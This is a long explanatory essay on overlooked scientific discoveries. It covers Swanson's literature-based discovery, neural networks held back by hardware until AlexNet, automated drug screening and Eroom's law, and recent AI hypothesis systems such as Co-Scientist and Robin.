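Researchers may be able to find some overlooked discoveries without a laboratory. Don Swanson, whose work on fish oil came up earlier, was a physicist who had become a professor of library science in Chicago. FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research, quotes the main argument of his 1986 essay "Undiscovered Public Knowledge". Suppose one paper reports that A causes B, and another that B causes C. Together they imply that A may cause C, but if nobody has read both, nobody knows this, even though both are in the library. Swanson insisted that such a link is new knowledge, not something people once knew and forgot.

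In the fish oil case, A was fish oil, B was a change in the blood, and C was Raynaud's disease. The blood became less viscous, and its platelets, the cells that start clots, became less likely to clump.

When Swanson wrote about migraine two years later, he described how he searched. He scanned 2,500 article titles containing "migraine" and noted other terms that might matter. One was "vasospasm", the sudden narrowing of a blood vessel, which appeared in several hundred titles. He guessed that a deficiency might be involved, so he kept only the articles indexed under "deficiency". Three of the four that remained were about magnesium. He dropped any link whose two terms already appeared together often, assuming that somebody had examined it. He discarded most of his guesses and ended with eleven connections between magnesium and migraine.

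Doctors later tested both ideas. In the Raynaud's trial, fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients with the primary form, which occurs on its own, but not for those with the secondary form, which results from another illness. Trials also gave some support to magnesium for migraine, and it has become a common treatment.

The method was less automatic than these successes suggest. Some Are Useful's *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* points out that Swanson had Raynaud's and frequent migraines. He chose topics he knew well as a patient, which probably helped him tell a promising link from a coincidence. A program that starts from every pair of topics lacks that experience.

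It would also find many false leads, because a chain of two true links need not make a third. If A and B have a correlation of 0.5, and so do B and C, then the correlation between A and C can lie anywhere in the range

0.25 ± 0.75,

which runs from −0.5 to 1. So A might even make C less likely. A treatment can also act on a disease in several ways that cancel out, and some of the published links will be wrong to begin with.

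### Literature-based discovery since Swanson

Swanson's work started a field called literature-based discovery, and he later helped build Arrowsmith, a program that looks for the linking terms. Elicit, a company that makes AI tools for researchers, reviewed the field in *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025). It found few discoveries that had led to clinical trials or approved drugs, and little use of the methods by working scientists.

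The best recent case is baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. In January 2020 the company BenevolentAI searched a database of relationships drawn from the literature for drugs that might treat COVID-19. Within two days it had cut 378 candidates to six, and it then chose baricitinib. A trial found that patients given the drug recovered faster, and American regulators authorised its emergency use that November. It helped a great deal that doctors already knew how safe the drug was and that many patients were available for a trial. Most hypotheses from the literature have neither advantage, so producing them faster mainly increases the number waiting to be tested.

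Researchers have also had trouble measuring the field's progress. For decades they tested new programs by checking whether the programs could rediscover Swanson's links, but there were very few of these links and they were already published. Another approach gives a program only the papers published before a certain date and checks whether later papers mention the pairs of terms it predicts. Many of these pairs are trivial, such as a disease and "inflammation".

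A 2019 study of thermoelectrics, materials that turn a difference in temperature into electricity, did better. Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a program on 3.3 million abstracts to represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts had similar lists. They then ranked materials by how similar the lists for their formulas were to the list for "thermoelectric". They made rankings for different cut-off years, using only earlier abstracts. The top fifty materials were on average eight times as likely as others to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years of the cut-off. Three of the top five for 2009 gave positive results within a decade.

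However, this kind of test rewards a program for predicting what researchers were about to do anyway. An excellent material that everyone would have gone on ignoring counts as a wrong answer. The results show that the literature contains useful clues, but not that the program can find what people would otherwise miss. To show that, somebody has to make and measure materials nobody planned to study, and Elicit found few discoveries of that kind in materials science.

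The same problem affects one of the best-known early results from language models. Google's AI Co-Scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, suggested that certain genetic elements in bacteria spread to new bacterial species by using the tails of different viruses that infect bacteria. The system produced this hypothesis, its top suggestion out of five, much faster than the research group that had already established it through years of experiments but had not yet published it.

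## Old neural-network methods on faster chips, 1986 to 2020

A published method can go unused for decades even when everyone in the field has heard of it. By 1989, researchers had published backpropagation and convolutional networks, the two main methods behind the later revolution in image recognition. Both worked on small problems, but few people expected much more of them for most of the next twenty years. That changed when chips designed for video games made large tests cheap.

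### Backpropagation and convolution

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a fixed curve called the activation function, and passes the output to the next layer. Training means finding weights that make the network's answers right. The obvious method, changing each weight slightly and rerunning the network to see whether the error falls, would take a million runs for a single round of adjustments to a network with a million weights.

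Backpropagation does the same job with one pass forwards and one backwards. It starts from the error E at the output and uses the chain rule of calculus to work out, layer by layer, how much the error depends on each weight w. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = w − η × ∂E/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. Several people discovered this independently. According to Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, the first version dates from 1963 and a reinvention from 1976. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986.

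A convolutional network needs far fewer weights than a fully connected one because it processes an image through a small window and uses the same weights at every position. The weights can be shared because an edge looks much the same in any part of a picture. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Connecting all of them to 4,096 units would take about 617 million weights, whereas 96 detectors with windows of 11 by 11 pixels need only 34,848. Kunihiko Fukushima had a network of this general design by 1982, and Yann LeCun's group trained one with backpropagation in 1989. That network learned to read handwritten digits from 7,291 tiny images in three days on a workstation.

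### Two decades of small tests

Many researchers then moved to support vector machines, which separate two categories with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Hinton explained in the lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation* that these took less expertise to use, gave repeatable results and had a better theory. In hindsight, he said, computers had been thousands of times too slow for backpropagation and the sets of labelled examples hundreds of times too small. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo attribute larger factors to Hinton, millions for the computers and thousands for the examples. They also list two mistakes of technique, bad starting weights and the wrong activation function. The factors are rough, but faster chips could fix only one of these four problems, the slow computers.

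Ordinary processors were poorly suited to neural networks because they fetch data through a single channel and work through instructions more or less in order, while a network needs huge numbers of multiplications that could all happen at once. Researchers knew this in the early 1980s, and some were already calling for highly parallel machines. One such machine, the Connection Machine, appeared in 1985. In an interview for Web of Stories, its designer, Danny Hillis, recalled that people tried neural networks on it, but that it was still thousands of times too slow.

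The speed came from graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once. Until 2007, training a network on a GPU meant rewriting the algorithm as a series of drawing operations. Then Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its chips.

Three years later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues came close to a pure test of computing power in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). They used plain backpropagation, an old activation function and no convolution. They trained on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and distorted the images slightly on every pass so that the same image rarely appeared twice. Their best network had 12 million weights and misread 0.35% of the 10,000 test digits. The previous record, from a more complex method, was 0.39%.

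Four digits in 10,000 is a tiny margin, so a more useful comparison is with a plain network from 2003, which had a single layer of 800 units between input and output and an error rate of 0.70%. Training the 2010 network took 114.5 hours on one graphics card, which ran backpropagation about forty times as fast as an ordinary processor. Without the card, the same run would have taken roughly six months. Cireşan and colleagues asked why nobody had published results for large plain networks. One reason was the training time, and another was that networks with many layers had not seemed to work better than shallow ones.

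### AlexNet

The result that changed most people's minds came in 2012, in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses allowed for each photograph. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the winner, now called AlexNet, a convolutional network with eight layers and 60 million weights. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs, going through the set about ninety times. This took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards with three gigabytes of memory each.

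AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which combined several classifiers built on hand-designed features. The 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which had also trained on a larger collection of photographs. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, so the averaging and extra data account for about three points of the eleven-point lead.

Little in the basic design was new. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, call it basically a convolutional network of the kind LeCun's group had been developing for many years. The advance was a result on a problem that other people cared about. A formerly sceptical vision researcher recalls in *Communications of the ACM* telling Hinton that the field would need to see results on the real-world datasets it used. Within a year or two of the contest, most of the field had switched to neural networks.

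### What the chips did not supply

Computing power would have achieved much less without large collections of labelled photographs. In a later epilogue, Krizhevsky and colleagues call one such collection, ImageNet, the "essential missing ingredient". Until shortly before the contest, most labelled collections had only tens of thousands of images. Fei-Fei Li's team at Princeton set out to build ImageNet with 14 million, in nearly 22,000 categories, and met a lot of scepticism, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The team was not working on better neural networks. People hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled the images.

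A faster chip could not have replaced the large collection of photographs. Even with 1.2 million of them, AlexNet tended to memorise its examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new photographs. With a much smaller collection, faster hardware would mainly have let it memorise the examples sooner.

AlexNet also used a different activation function from most older networks, which used S-shaped curves such as the hyperbolic tangent. These curves are nearly flat for large inputs, and backpropagation multiplies their slopes from layer to layer. At an input of 2, the slope of the hyperbolic tangent is about 0.07. Ignoring the weights, five such layers multiply the error signal by about 0.07⁵, or less than two millionths, so the early layers hardly learn. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, x), whose slope is 1 for every positive input. In a small test by Krizhevsky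 and colleagues, a network with ReLUs reached a given training error six times faster than one with the hyperbolic tangent.

The ReLU came from neuroscience, and an experiment that needed little computing confirmed its value. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) compared it with the hyperbolic tangent on four sets of small images. In networks trained directly from random weights, the ReLU had a lower error on all four. For example, the error fell from 1.57% to 1.43% on digits and from 19.29% to 16.40% on pictures of toys. They had wondered whether the ReLU's zero slope for negative inputs would block learning, so they also tried a smoothed version, which did worse than the ReLU on all four sets.

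Researchers running a small search over activation functions in 1986 could easily have included the ReLU, max(0, x), but they might well have discarded it. In a modern reconstruction of LeCun's 1989 network, changing only the activation function to the ReLU brings no substantial gain. The advantage is much larger in bigger, deeper networks, which required too much computation to train in the 1980s.

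Better starting weights came from measurement and a short calculation. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, recorded the signals inside networks during training and worked out how the starting weights affected them. If each unit has n inputs and the weights have variance v, a layer multiplies the variance of the signal by about nv. The usual recipe drew weights evenly between −1/√n and 1/√n. Their variance is 1/(3n), so each layer cut the signal's variance to a third and five layers cut it to 1/243. Glorot and Bengio proposed a variance of

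v = 2 / (n_in + n_out),

where n_in and n_out are the sizes of the layers on either side. When the two are equal, nv is 1 and the signal neither fades nor grows.

Researchers could have done this algebra in 1986. A search over many starting ranges might have found the same answer without it, but someone would first have had to suspect that the starting range was the problem. AlexNet did not use the formula, and all its starting weights came from one narrow distribution.

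Dropout, another part of AlexNet, switches off each unit in certain layers with a probability of one half every time the network processes a training example. Units then can't depend on particular other units, which reduces memorising of the training examples. Researchers already knew that averaging many different networks improves accuracy, but training many large ones took too much computing. Dropout gives a similar benefit for about twice the training time of one network.

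Several of these improvements would have run on the computers of 1989. In the reconstruction of LeCun's network, adding dropout, ReLUs, slightly shifted copies of the images, a different error measure and a newer way of adjusting the weights cuts the misread digits from 82 to 32 out of 2,007, with the same network size and training images. Training takes about four times as long, so the original workstation would have needed about twelve days instead of three. Researchers therefore overlooked this combination of techniques for about twenty years, but large networks don't count as overlooked in 1989 because the hardware for them did not exist.

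### A search with 23 game consoles

Just before AlexNet, Pinto, Doukhan and colleagues (2009) tried the kind of mass search that optimists recommend. In *A High-Throughput Screening Approach*, they generated 7,500 designs for vision networks at random, then trained and screened them in about a week on a cluster of 23 PlayStation 3 consoles. They estimated that this would have taken more than two years with conventional software. The screening test required each network to tell computer-drawn cars from planes. It was a good way to pick designs, since the best ones also did well on boats, animals and faces, and generally beat five established vision systems.

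About one design in 500 stood out. At that rate, someone who built twenty designs by hand would have had a 4% chance of including a good one (1 − 0.998²⁰). The group kept the best five from each batch of 2,500, so the rate partly reflects this choice of cutoff.

However, all 7,500 designs learned their features from unlabelled video, and only a simple classifier at the end learned from labelled images. None trained the whole network on labels by backpropagation, as AlexNet did three years later. With more consoles, Pinto and colleagues would have found better designs of the same type but not AlexNet, because they had left that training method out of the search space. They also pointed out that when a small model fails, nobody can tell whether the idea is wrong or the model is too small.

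### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), draws a general argument from seventy years of AI research. He argues that the price of computation keeps falling exponentially, but researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay the same, so they build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. In his account, this helps at first and is satisfying, but later progress stalls. The breakthrough then comes from general methods that can use far more computation, mainly search and learning.

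Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

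If Sutton is right, simple, general methods that lost to specialised ones when computing was expensive are a good place to look for overlooked techniques. But this doesn't justify running many small trials. AlexNet won because it put a lot of computation into one system. Automated tests of ten thousand tiny networks in 1995 would probably have suggested that support vector machines were better.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). One weakness in Sutton's vision example is that convolution is itself human knowledge about images. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose convolutional networks partly because these make "strong and mostly correct assumptions" about images. *How far can we go without convolution* (2015) tested how much this matters. With several improvements and distorted training images, a network without convolution performed almost as well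 as a decent convolutional one. Sutton acknowledges that modern networks keep convolution but says they use little other human knowledge of this kind. So the lesson is probably to build in a few very general facts, which people still have to identify.

### Hooker's hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then at Google, used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker argues that a method can look like a failure if it lacks any one of several things it needs, including suitable chips and programming tools. Researchers can rarely change the chips, because a new one typically takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop and makes commercial sense only if it will be used for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design chips for methods that already have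 customers.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example of a method delayed by unsuitable hardware. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Programming languages added to the delay, because until the mid-1990s AI researchers favoured LISP and Prolog, which suited programs made of logical rules but were awkward for neural networks. LeCun (2019) agrees in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software greatly influenced progress in the field.

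Hooker's argument implies that good methods may lie unused today because they suit machines that nobody makes. One candidate is the capsule network, a design meant to handle rotated objects and the relation of parts to wholes better than convolution. Its operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for the large matrix multiplications of standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) likewise warns that chips tuned to transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, an alternative to today's usual language models.

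More computing of the present kind could therefore leave part of the overhang untouched. A million more GPUs would make standard networks cheaper but would help much less with methods that GPUs run badly. Cheaper chip design and manufacturing would help those methods more, as would software that writes fast code for them. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers develop algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available, which could also give manufacturers a reason to build it.

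Sometimes the hardware catches up without any such effort. Researchers can shrink a trained network by removing individual weights, but this brought little benefit on the chips of 2020. Hooker expected the next few generations of chips to fix this, and the first chips with some support for such networks were already on sale. However, removing weights had a clear commercial use, which capsule networks lacked.

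### Methods that more computing did not rescue

Sutton and Hooker both choose their examples after the fact. Because backpropagation later succeeded, people remember that researchers once neglected it. To learn how often better hardware makes an abandoned method useful, somebody would have to list the methods that researchers had abandoned by 1990, run each on modern hardware, and count how many became useful. Neither Sutton nor Hooker does this, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

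More computing cannot make every method work. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 had a single layer of adjustable weights. Suppose such a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should switch on only when exactly one of them is 1. It switches on when the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold t. Each weight must therefore exceed t, and t cannot be negative, because the unit has to stay off when both inputs are 0. It follows that w₁ + w₂ also exceeds t, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1. No amount of training fixes this, although adding a second layer does.

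Programs made of hand-written logical rules are a less clear case. They were the mainstream of AI research from the 1960s to the mid-1980s and had programming languages that suited them. Computers have since become vastly faster, but these programs have not regained their lead in vision or speech. This may be because today's chips favour neural networks, but if chips could explain every failure, no failure would count against the argument.

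### How early somebody could have found out

Backpropagation and convolution had been in print for more than twenty years when AlexNet won. Their value had stayed hidden mainly because a large enough test cost too much. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that the computing power a euro buys grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. At those rates, AlexNet's five or six days of training would have taken between 1.5 and 15 years on equipment of the same price in 2002, and at least 150 years in 1992. At the hundredfold rate, a sponsor willing to spend twenty times as much in 2002 could have completed the training in about a month.

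The sponsor would also have needed something like ImageNet and a reason to believe in the project, which the small tests of the time did little to provide. Measured from the release of CUDA in 2007, the delay was only five years, short by the standards of Potter's list. If small trials had been easier to run in the 1990s, researchers would have found some useful tricks, such as dropout, but they would also have seen more results in which neural networks looked mediocre. AI agents that now look for better training methods by experimenting on small models could be misled in the same way.

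## Automated drug screening, 1990 to 2026

From about 1990, drug companies automated much of the work of making and testing candidate drugs, the kind of change that optimists now hope for in other fields. The cost of each test fell steeply. The number of new drugs per dollar of research kept falling until about 2010, though it should have started to rise if a shortage of tests had been holding medicine back.

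### Making and testing a compound library

Combinatorial chemistry makes many new compounds at once. *Combinatorial technology revitalized by DNA‐encoding* (Furka, 2021) reviews the split-and-pool method, which Furka invented nearly forty years earlier. A chemist divides a batch of tiny beads into, say, 100 portions and attaches a different chemical building block to the beads in each portion. The chemist then mixes all the beads, divides them into 100 portions again, and attaches a second block in the same way. After three rounds, the chemist has run only 300 reactions, and the beads carry 100³ = 1,000,000 different compounds, with one kind on each bead.

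The result is a mixture, so when something in it works, chemists still have to find out which compound it was. Furka gives this as one reason the method did not produce as many drugs as people expected. Chemists later dealt with the problem by adding a short piece of DNA at each step as a label. They pour the mixture over a protein, keep whatever sticks, and read the labels. These libraries can hold billions of compounds.

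High-throughput screening is the automated testing of such libraries. The compounds sit in the many small wells of a plastic plate. A robot adds the target to each well, usually a protein that seems to play a part in the disease, along with a substance whose colour or glow depends on how active the protein is. A reader measures the light from every well, and software lists the wells where the signal rose or fell by more than a set amount. Chemists retest these hits and modify the best molecules to make them stronger and safer. Researchers then test the modified molecules in animals, and finally in people.

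In the early 1990s the best laboratories tested about 2,500 compounds a week, so a collection of 250,000 took two years, according to *Engineering biology and automation*. Plates then had 96 wells, and later ones had 384 or 1,536. *From Ocean to Medicine* puts the later rate at 100,000 to a million compounds a day, enough to test the same collection in two and a half days at most. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quotes estimates that the cost of testing a library against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s, and that the number of compounds one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s.

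### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues published "Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency", which Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* summarises. They found that the number of new drugs American regulators approved per billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. That is about 6.7 halvings in sixty years, so a dollar of research produced roughly a hundredth as many new drugs in 2010 as in 1950. They called this trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

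Eroom's law describes the rising cost of developing each new drug, but the number of new drugs approved each year did not fall. Scannell reports 20 to 30 approvals a year until about 2010 and roughly twice as many since (*Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*). The decline in productivity began some forty years before the screening robots arrived, so the robots cannot have started it. The remaining question is why such large savings early in the process did not reverse it.

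The 2012 paper proposed four causes. The "better than the Beatles" problem is that each new drug has to compete with every good older one, much as a new song would struggle to sell if it had to be better than the Beatles and their records were nearly free. The "cautious regulator" problem is that drug disasters lead to stricter safety rules, which regulators seldom relax. The "throw money at it" tendency is the industry's habit of answering competition with more staff and more projects. The "basic research–brute force bias" is companies' tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances of success in patients.

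Only the last of these is about the value of extra trials, and Scannell later worked it out in mathematical form with Jim Bosley.

### Why a better test can beat more candidates

In Scannell and Bosley's model, every candidate has a score in the test, Y, and a true value, R, which is how well it would do in patients. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them, ρ, measures test validity. If ρ is 1, the test ranks the candidates perfectly, and if ρ is 0, its scores are useless. A company takes a candidate forward when Y reaches a threshold y_t, and the candidate is a real success when R reaches a threshold r_t. The share of real successes among the candidates taken forward is

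P(Y ≥ y_t and R ≥ r_t) / P(Y ≥ y_t).

Testing more candidates lets the company set y_t higher, because it can afford to reject more of them.

A simplified version shows how the numbers behave. Suppose one candidate in a hundred would work in patients, which puts r_t at 2.33, and the company takes forward only the candidate with the top score. The best of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.24 on average, the best of 10,000 about 3.85, and the best of a million about 4.86. Candidates with a score of y have an average true value of ρy, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²) around it. The chance that the winner really works is therefore about

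1 − Φ((2.33 − ρy) / √(1 − ρ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. With a correlation of 0.4 and 1,000 candidates, the fraction in the brackets is (2.33 − 1.30)/0.92, or about 1.12, and the chance is 13%.

| Correlation of test with outcome | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 13% | 20% | 34% |
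| 0.5 | 21% | 32% | 55% |

Testing ten times as many candidates raises the chance from 13% to 20%, while using a test with a correlation of 0.5 on the original thousand raises it to 21%. When the test is very poor, raising its correlation by 0.1 helps more than testing even a thousand times as many candidates.

This happens because the winning score grows slowly. Screening ten times as many candidates raises it by about a fifth, from 3.24 to 3.85, and only the fraction ρ of that score carries over to the patient. Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 increases what carries over by a quarter. Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern over much of the range they examined, and in some cases a change of 0.1 in ρ offset a hundredfold change in the number of candidates. They suggest that many people who work in drug discovery would consider such a change in ρ too small to notice, although a tenfold increase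 in a robot's speed is obvious. The table also shows that screening more candidates helps a lot once the test is reasonably good.

Companies normally use several tests in a row, but this makes up for poor validity only if they start with more candidates. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. With a single test that has a correlation of 0.9, a company needs 14 candidates for each success. With three tests that have correlations of 0.6, it needs 70, because each test also rejects good candidates. An extra test can lower the share of successes if it mostly repeats an earlier test and poorly predicts results in patients.

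Scannell and Bosley suspect that the industry's tests have become less valid over time because the best ones led to effective drugs, which left little reason to keep using those tests. For instance, tests on animals with bacterial infections predicted quite reliably which antibiotics would work in people. Companies found those antibiotics, the patents expired, and little profit remained in looking for more. Research moved to conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, for which nobody has a good laboratory test. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers also tried many compounds on patients early on, which was slow and would horrify people today, but measured almost exactly the effects that mattered.

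The arithmetic is convincing, and Scannell and Bosley often got similar results when they replaced the bell curve with other distributions. Their explanation of the history is still a hypothesis, because measuring ρ for a laboratory test would require giving patients a large number of drugs, including many that had failed the test, and nobody will do that. A modest fall in validity could have cancelled the gains from automation, but the model cannot show that it did.

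### Other explanations for the decline

Screening and combinatorial chemistry have produced drugs. *Mixture-Based Combinatorial Libraries from Small Individual Peptide Libraries* names sorafenib, a cancer drug that American regulators approved in 2005, as the first to come from combinatorial chemistry. Companies had taken up the method well over a decade earlier, but developing a drug takes about that long.

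The early libraries were also poor. *Development of Novel Drugs from Marine Surface Associated Microorganisms* says they "provided more quantity than quality". Meanwhile, according to *A Historical Overview of Natural Products in Drug Discovery*, many large companies closed their programmes on natural products, such as extracts from soil microbes, and disbanded or sold their collections. The companies were therefore testing more compounds from a pool that may have held fewer good candidates. If only one candidate in a thousand would work instead of one in a hundred, every figure in the table would be lower. This weakness is specific to those libraries, and better chemistry could correct it.

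Competition from an improving stock of older drugs explains part of the decline. Generic drugs, the cheap copies that appear when patents expire, made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. They often cost about a tenth as much as the originals. Scannell points out that this removes the reward for new ideas in areas where existing drugs already work well, even if the ideas are no harder to find. Some good drugs may therefore be overlooked because nobody could make money from them. Cheap screening would do little to change that unless it also made the rest of development cheap.

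*The productivity crisis in pharmaceutical R&D* (2011), which examined more than 28,000 compounds, linked the decline to a shift of investment towards diseases where drugs often fail. Stricter rules also raise the cost of proving that a drug works, so approvals per dollar could fall even while laboratories were finding more good candidates. Eroom's law is therefore a poor measure of the hit rate of screening, but it does show that making one stage far cheaper was not enough to make new drugs cheaper.

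The recovery after 2010 fits the argument about validity quite well. Researchers can now use genetics to identify patients whose disease comes from the same faulty gene, then build a laboratory test around that fault. Many of the new approvals are for rare diseases and certain cancers of this kind. But each of these drugs helps fewer people, and the recovery is modest compared with the earlier fall.

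### Choosing candidates with AI

Doctors were slow to find some uses of existing drugs. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug. Researchers understood its action well by 2010, but nobody discovered that this action protects hearing until a mass screen ten years later. By their count, a new use for ketamine came 22 years after the insights behind it. Both cases support the optimists' view that there are overlooked uses to find, and dabrafenib also shows that mass screening can find them.

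Language models can search the literature for such uses before anyone runs a screen. Google's Co-Scientist, which earlier matched an unpublished finding about bacteria, runs many copies of the Gemini language model on different tasks. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how some copies write hypotheses, others check them against the literature, and others compare them in pairs. The system uses the comparisons to give each hypothesis a rating like a chess player's, then rewrites the best ones and repeats the process.

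Across 203 research goals, the system's ratings of its own output kept rising the longer it ran, but they weren't checked against independent ground truth. Biologists who judged its output on eleven of the goals preferred it to other models' output, though they too were judging ideas rather than results. In Scannell and Bosley's terms, the rating is a test that costs very little to run but whose correlation with real outcomes is unknown.

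Gottweis and colleagues tested some of the ideas in the laboratory. They gave the system a list of 2,300 approved drugs and asked for new uses against cancer. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, oncologists picked five of the thirty top-ranked drugs, and three inhibited leukaemia cells. They also asked the system for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. In the most sensitive of four types of leukaemia cell, it reached half its full effect at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar in cells without leukaemia. Two of the other types needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose strong enough for them would probably harm other cells first.

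Despite these seemingly high hit rates, the system saved little work, because a robot could test all 2,300 drugs against the same cells, at a single dose, in a day, using six 384-well plates. The system could save much more work on combinations, since 2,300 drugs make about 2.6 million pairs and 2 billion sets of three. The group tested seven combinations that the system had proposed. Most of the drugs strengthened each other's effects in one type of leukaemia cell, but the results were mixed in another, where some drugs weakened each other's effects.

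Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, also analyses the experiments and uses the results to choose the next ones. Ghareeb and colleagues gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin listed ten possible mechanisms from the literature and chose to test whether a drug makes certain cells of the retina swallow more debris. It then ranked thirty drugs, and the researchers tested the top five. One, a laboratory compound called Y-27632, worked. They tested ten more in a second round, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. The whole project took two and a half months from the first idea for the system to the finished paper, according to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025).

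In the first version of the paper, Robin's analysis showed ripasudil increasing the swallowing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment showed a 1.75-fold increase. *Put the Lab in the Loop* reports that the version Nature published in May 2026 gives 1.89-fold for Robin and 1.75-fold for the human analysis. The drug appears to work in the test either way, but a program that ranked thousands of results by such figures would tend to put its largest overestimates at the top.

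The experiment also departed from Robin's proposal to feed the cells what they swallow in the eye, which is fragments of the retina's light-sensing cells. The researchers used fluorescent beads because these were available. The published version adds a check in cells taken from human retinas, but the group had not tested ripasudil in patients with the disease.

Researchers had overlooked ripasudil for this disease only in a narrow sense. A single earlier paper had shown that Y-27632 makes sluggish retinal cells swallow more, and researchers had already suggested drugs of the same family for the "wet" form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. Another group was testing ripasudil in mice with wet-type damage, and *RPE With ROCK-Mediated Epithelial-Mesenchymal Transition as a Key Contributor of Subretinal Fibrosis* reports that the drug reduced scarring. Robin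 made the kind of link that Swanson made by hand, but it did so quickly, and a laboratory was ready to test it.

### Results in patients

One of Co-Scientist's successes shows that a drug can act on cells but do little for patients. Binimetinib, a skin cancer drug, acted on three of the four types of leukaemia cell at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar. Yet an earlier trial had found that it did little on its own for patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving the drug to newly diagnosed patients instead, but a further analysis by the same system recommended it for frail patients who had already had many treatments, a group much closer to the one in the trial. The best counterexample is baricitinib, an arthritis drug that BenevolentAI proposed for COVID-19 and that did help patients.

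Evidence on AI-discovered drugs was still thin in 2024, when Jayatunga and colleagues counted the completed trials. About 80 to 90% of these drugs had succeeded in phase I, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. In phase II, which gives the first real evidence of whether a drug works, only ten drugs had completed trials and about 40% had succeeded, close to the industry's usual rate. This roughly fits Scannell's argument that AI has made most progress in chemistry, where good tests and data exist, and much less in predicting which mechanisms matter in a disease. Results in 2025 for rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease whose target and molecule both came from AI, were more encouraging. Over twelve weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo, but each group had fewer than twenty patients.

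Time is also a constraint. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, argues that grants, ethics approvals, recruiting patients and breeding mice set the pace of biomedical research. If reading and thinking up hypotheses take only 5% of a project's time, speeding them up saves little. Blekhman gives the example of Capable, a start-up that says it can go from a drug design to laboratory data in 24 hours. It reached that speed largely by keeping its own animals, with vets on standby and protocols approved in advance.

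That argument leaves out the benefit of choosing better drug candidates. Most of the cost of a new drug comes from candidates that fail. If one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds, a company pays for ten sets of trials per approval. If AI raised the rate to one in five, the company would pay for five, even if no trial ran any faster. Researchers don't yet know whether rankings from systems like Robin can do this, because they have mostly tested only the top candidates. A reader of Blekhman's essay proposed a cheap first check in which every screen would include two or three low-ranked candidates, and researchers would compare their hit rate with that of the top-ranked ones.

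## Economists' models of the search for ideas, 1997 to 2026

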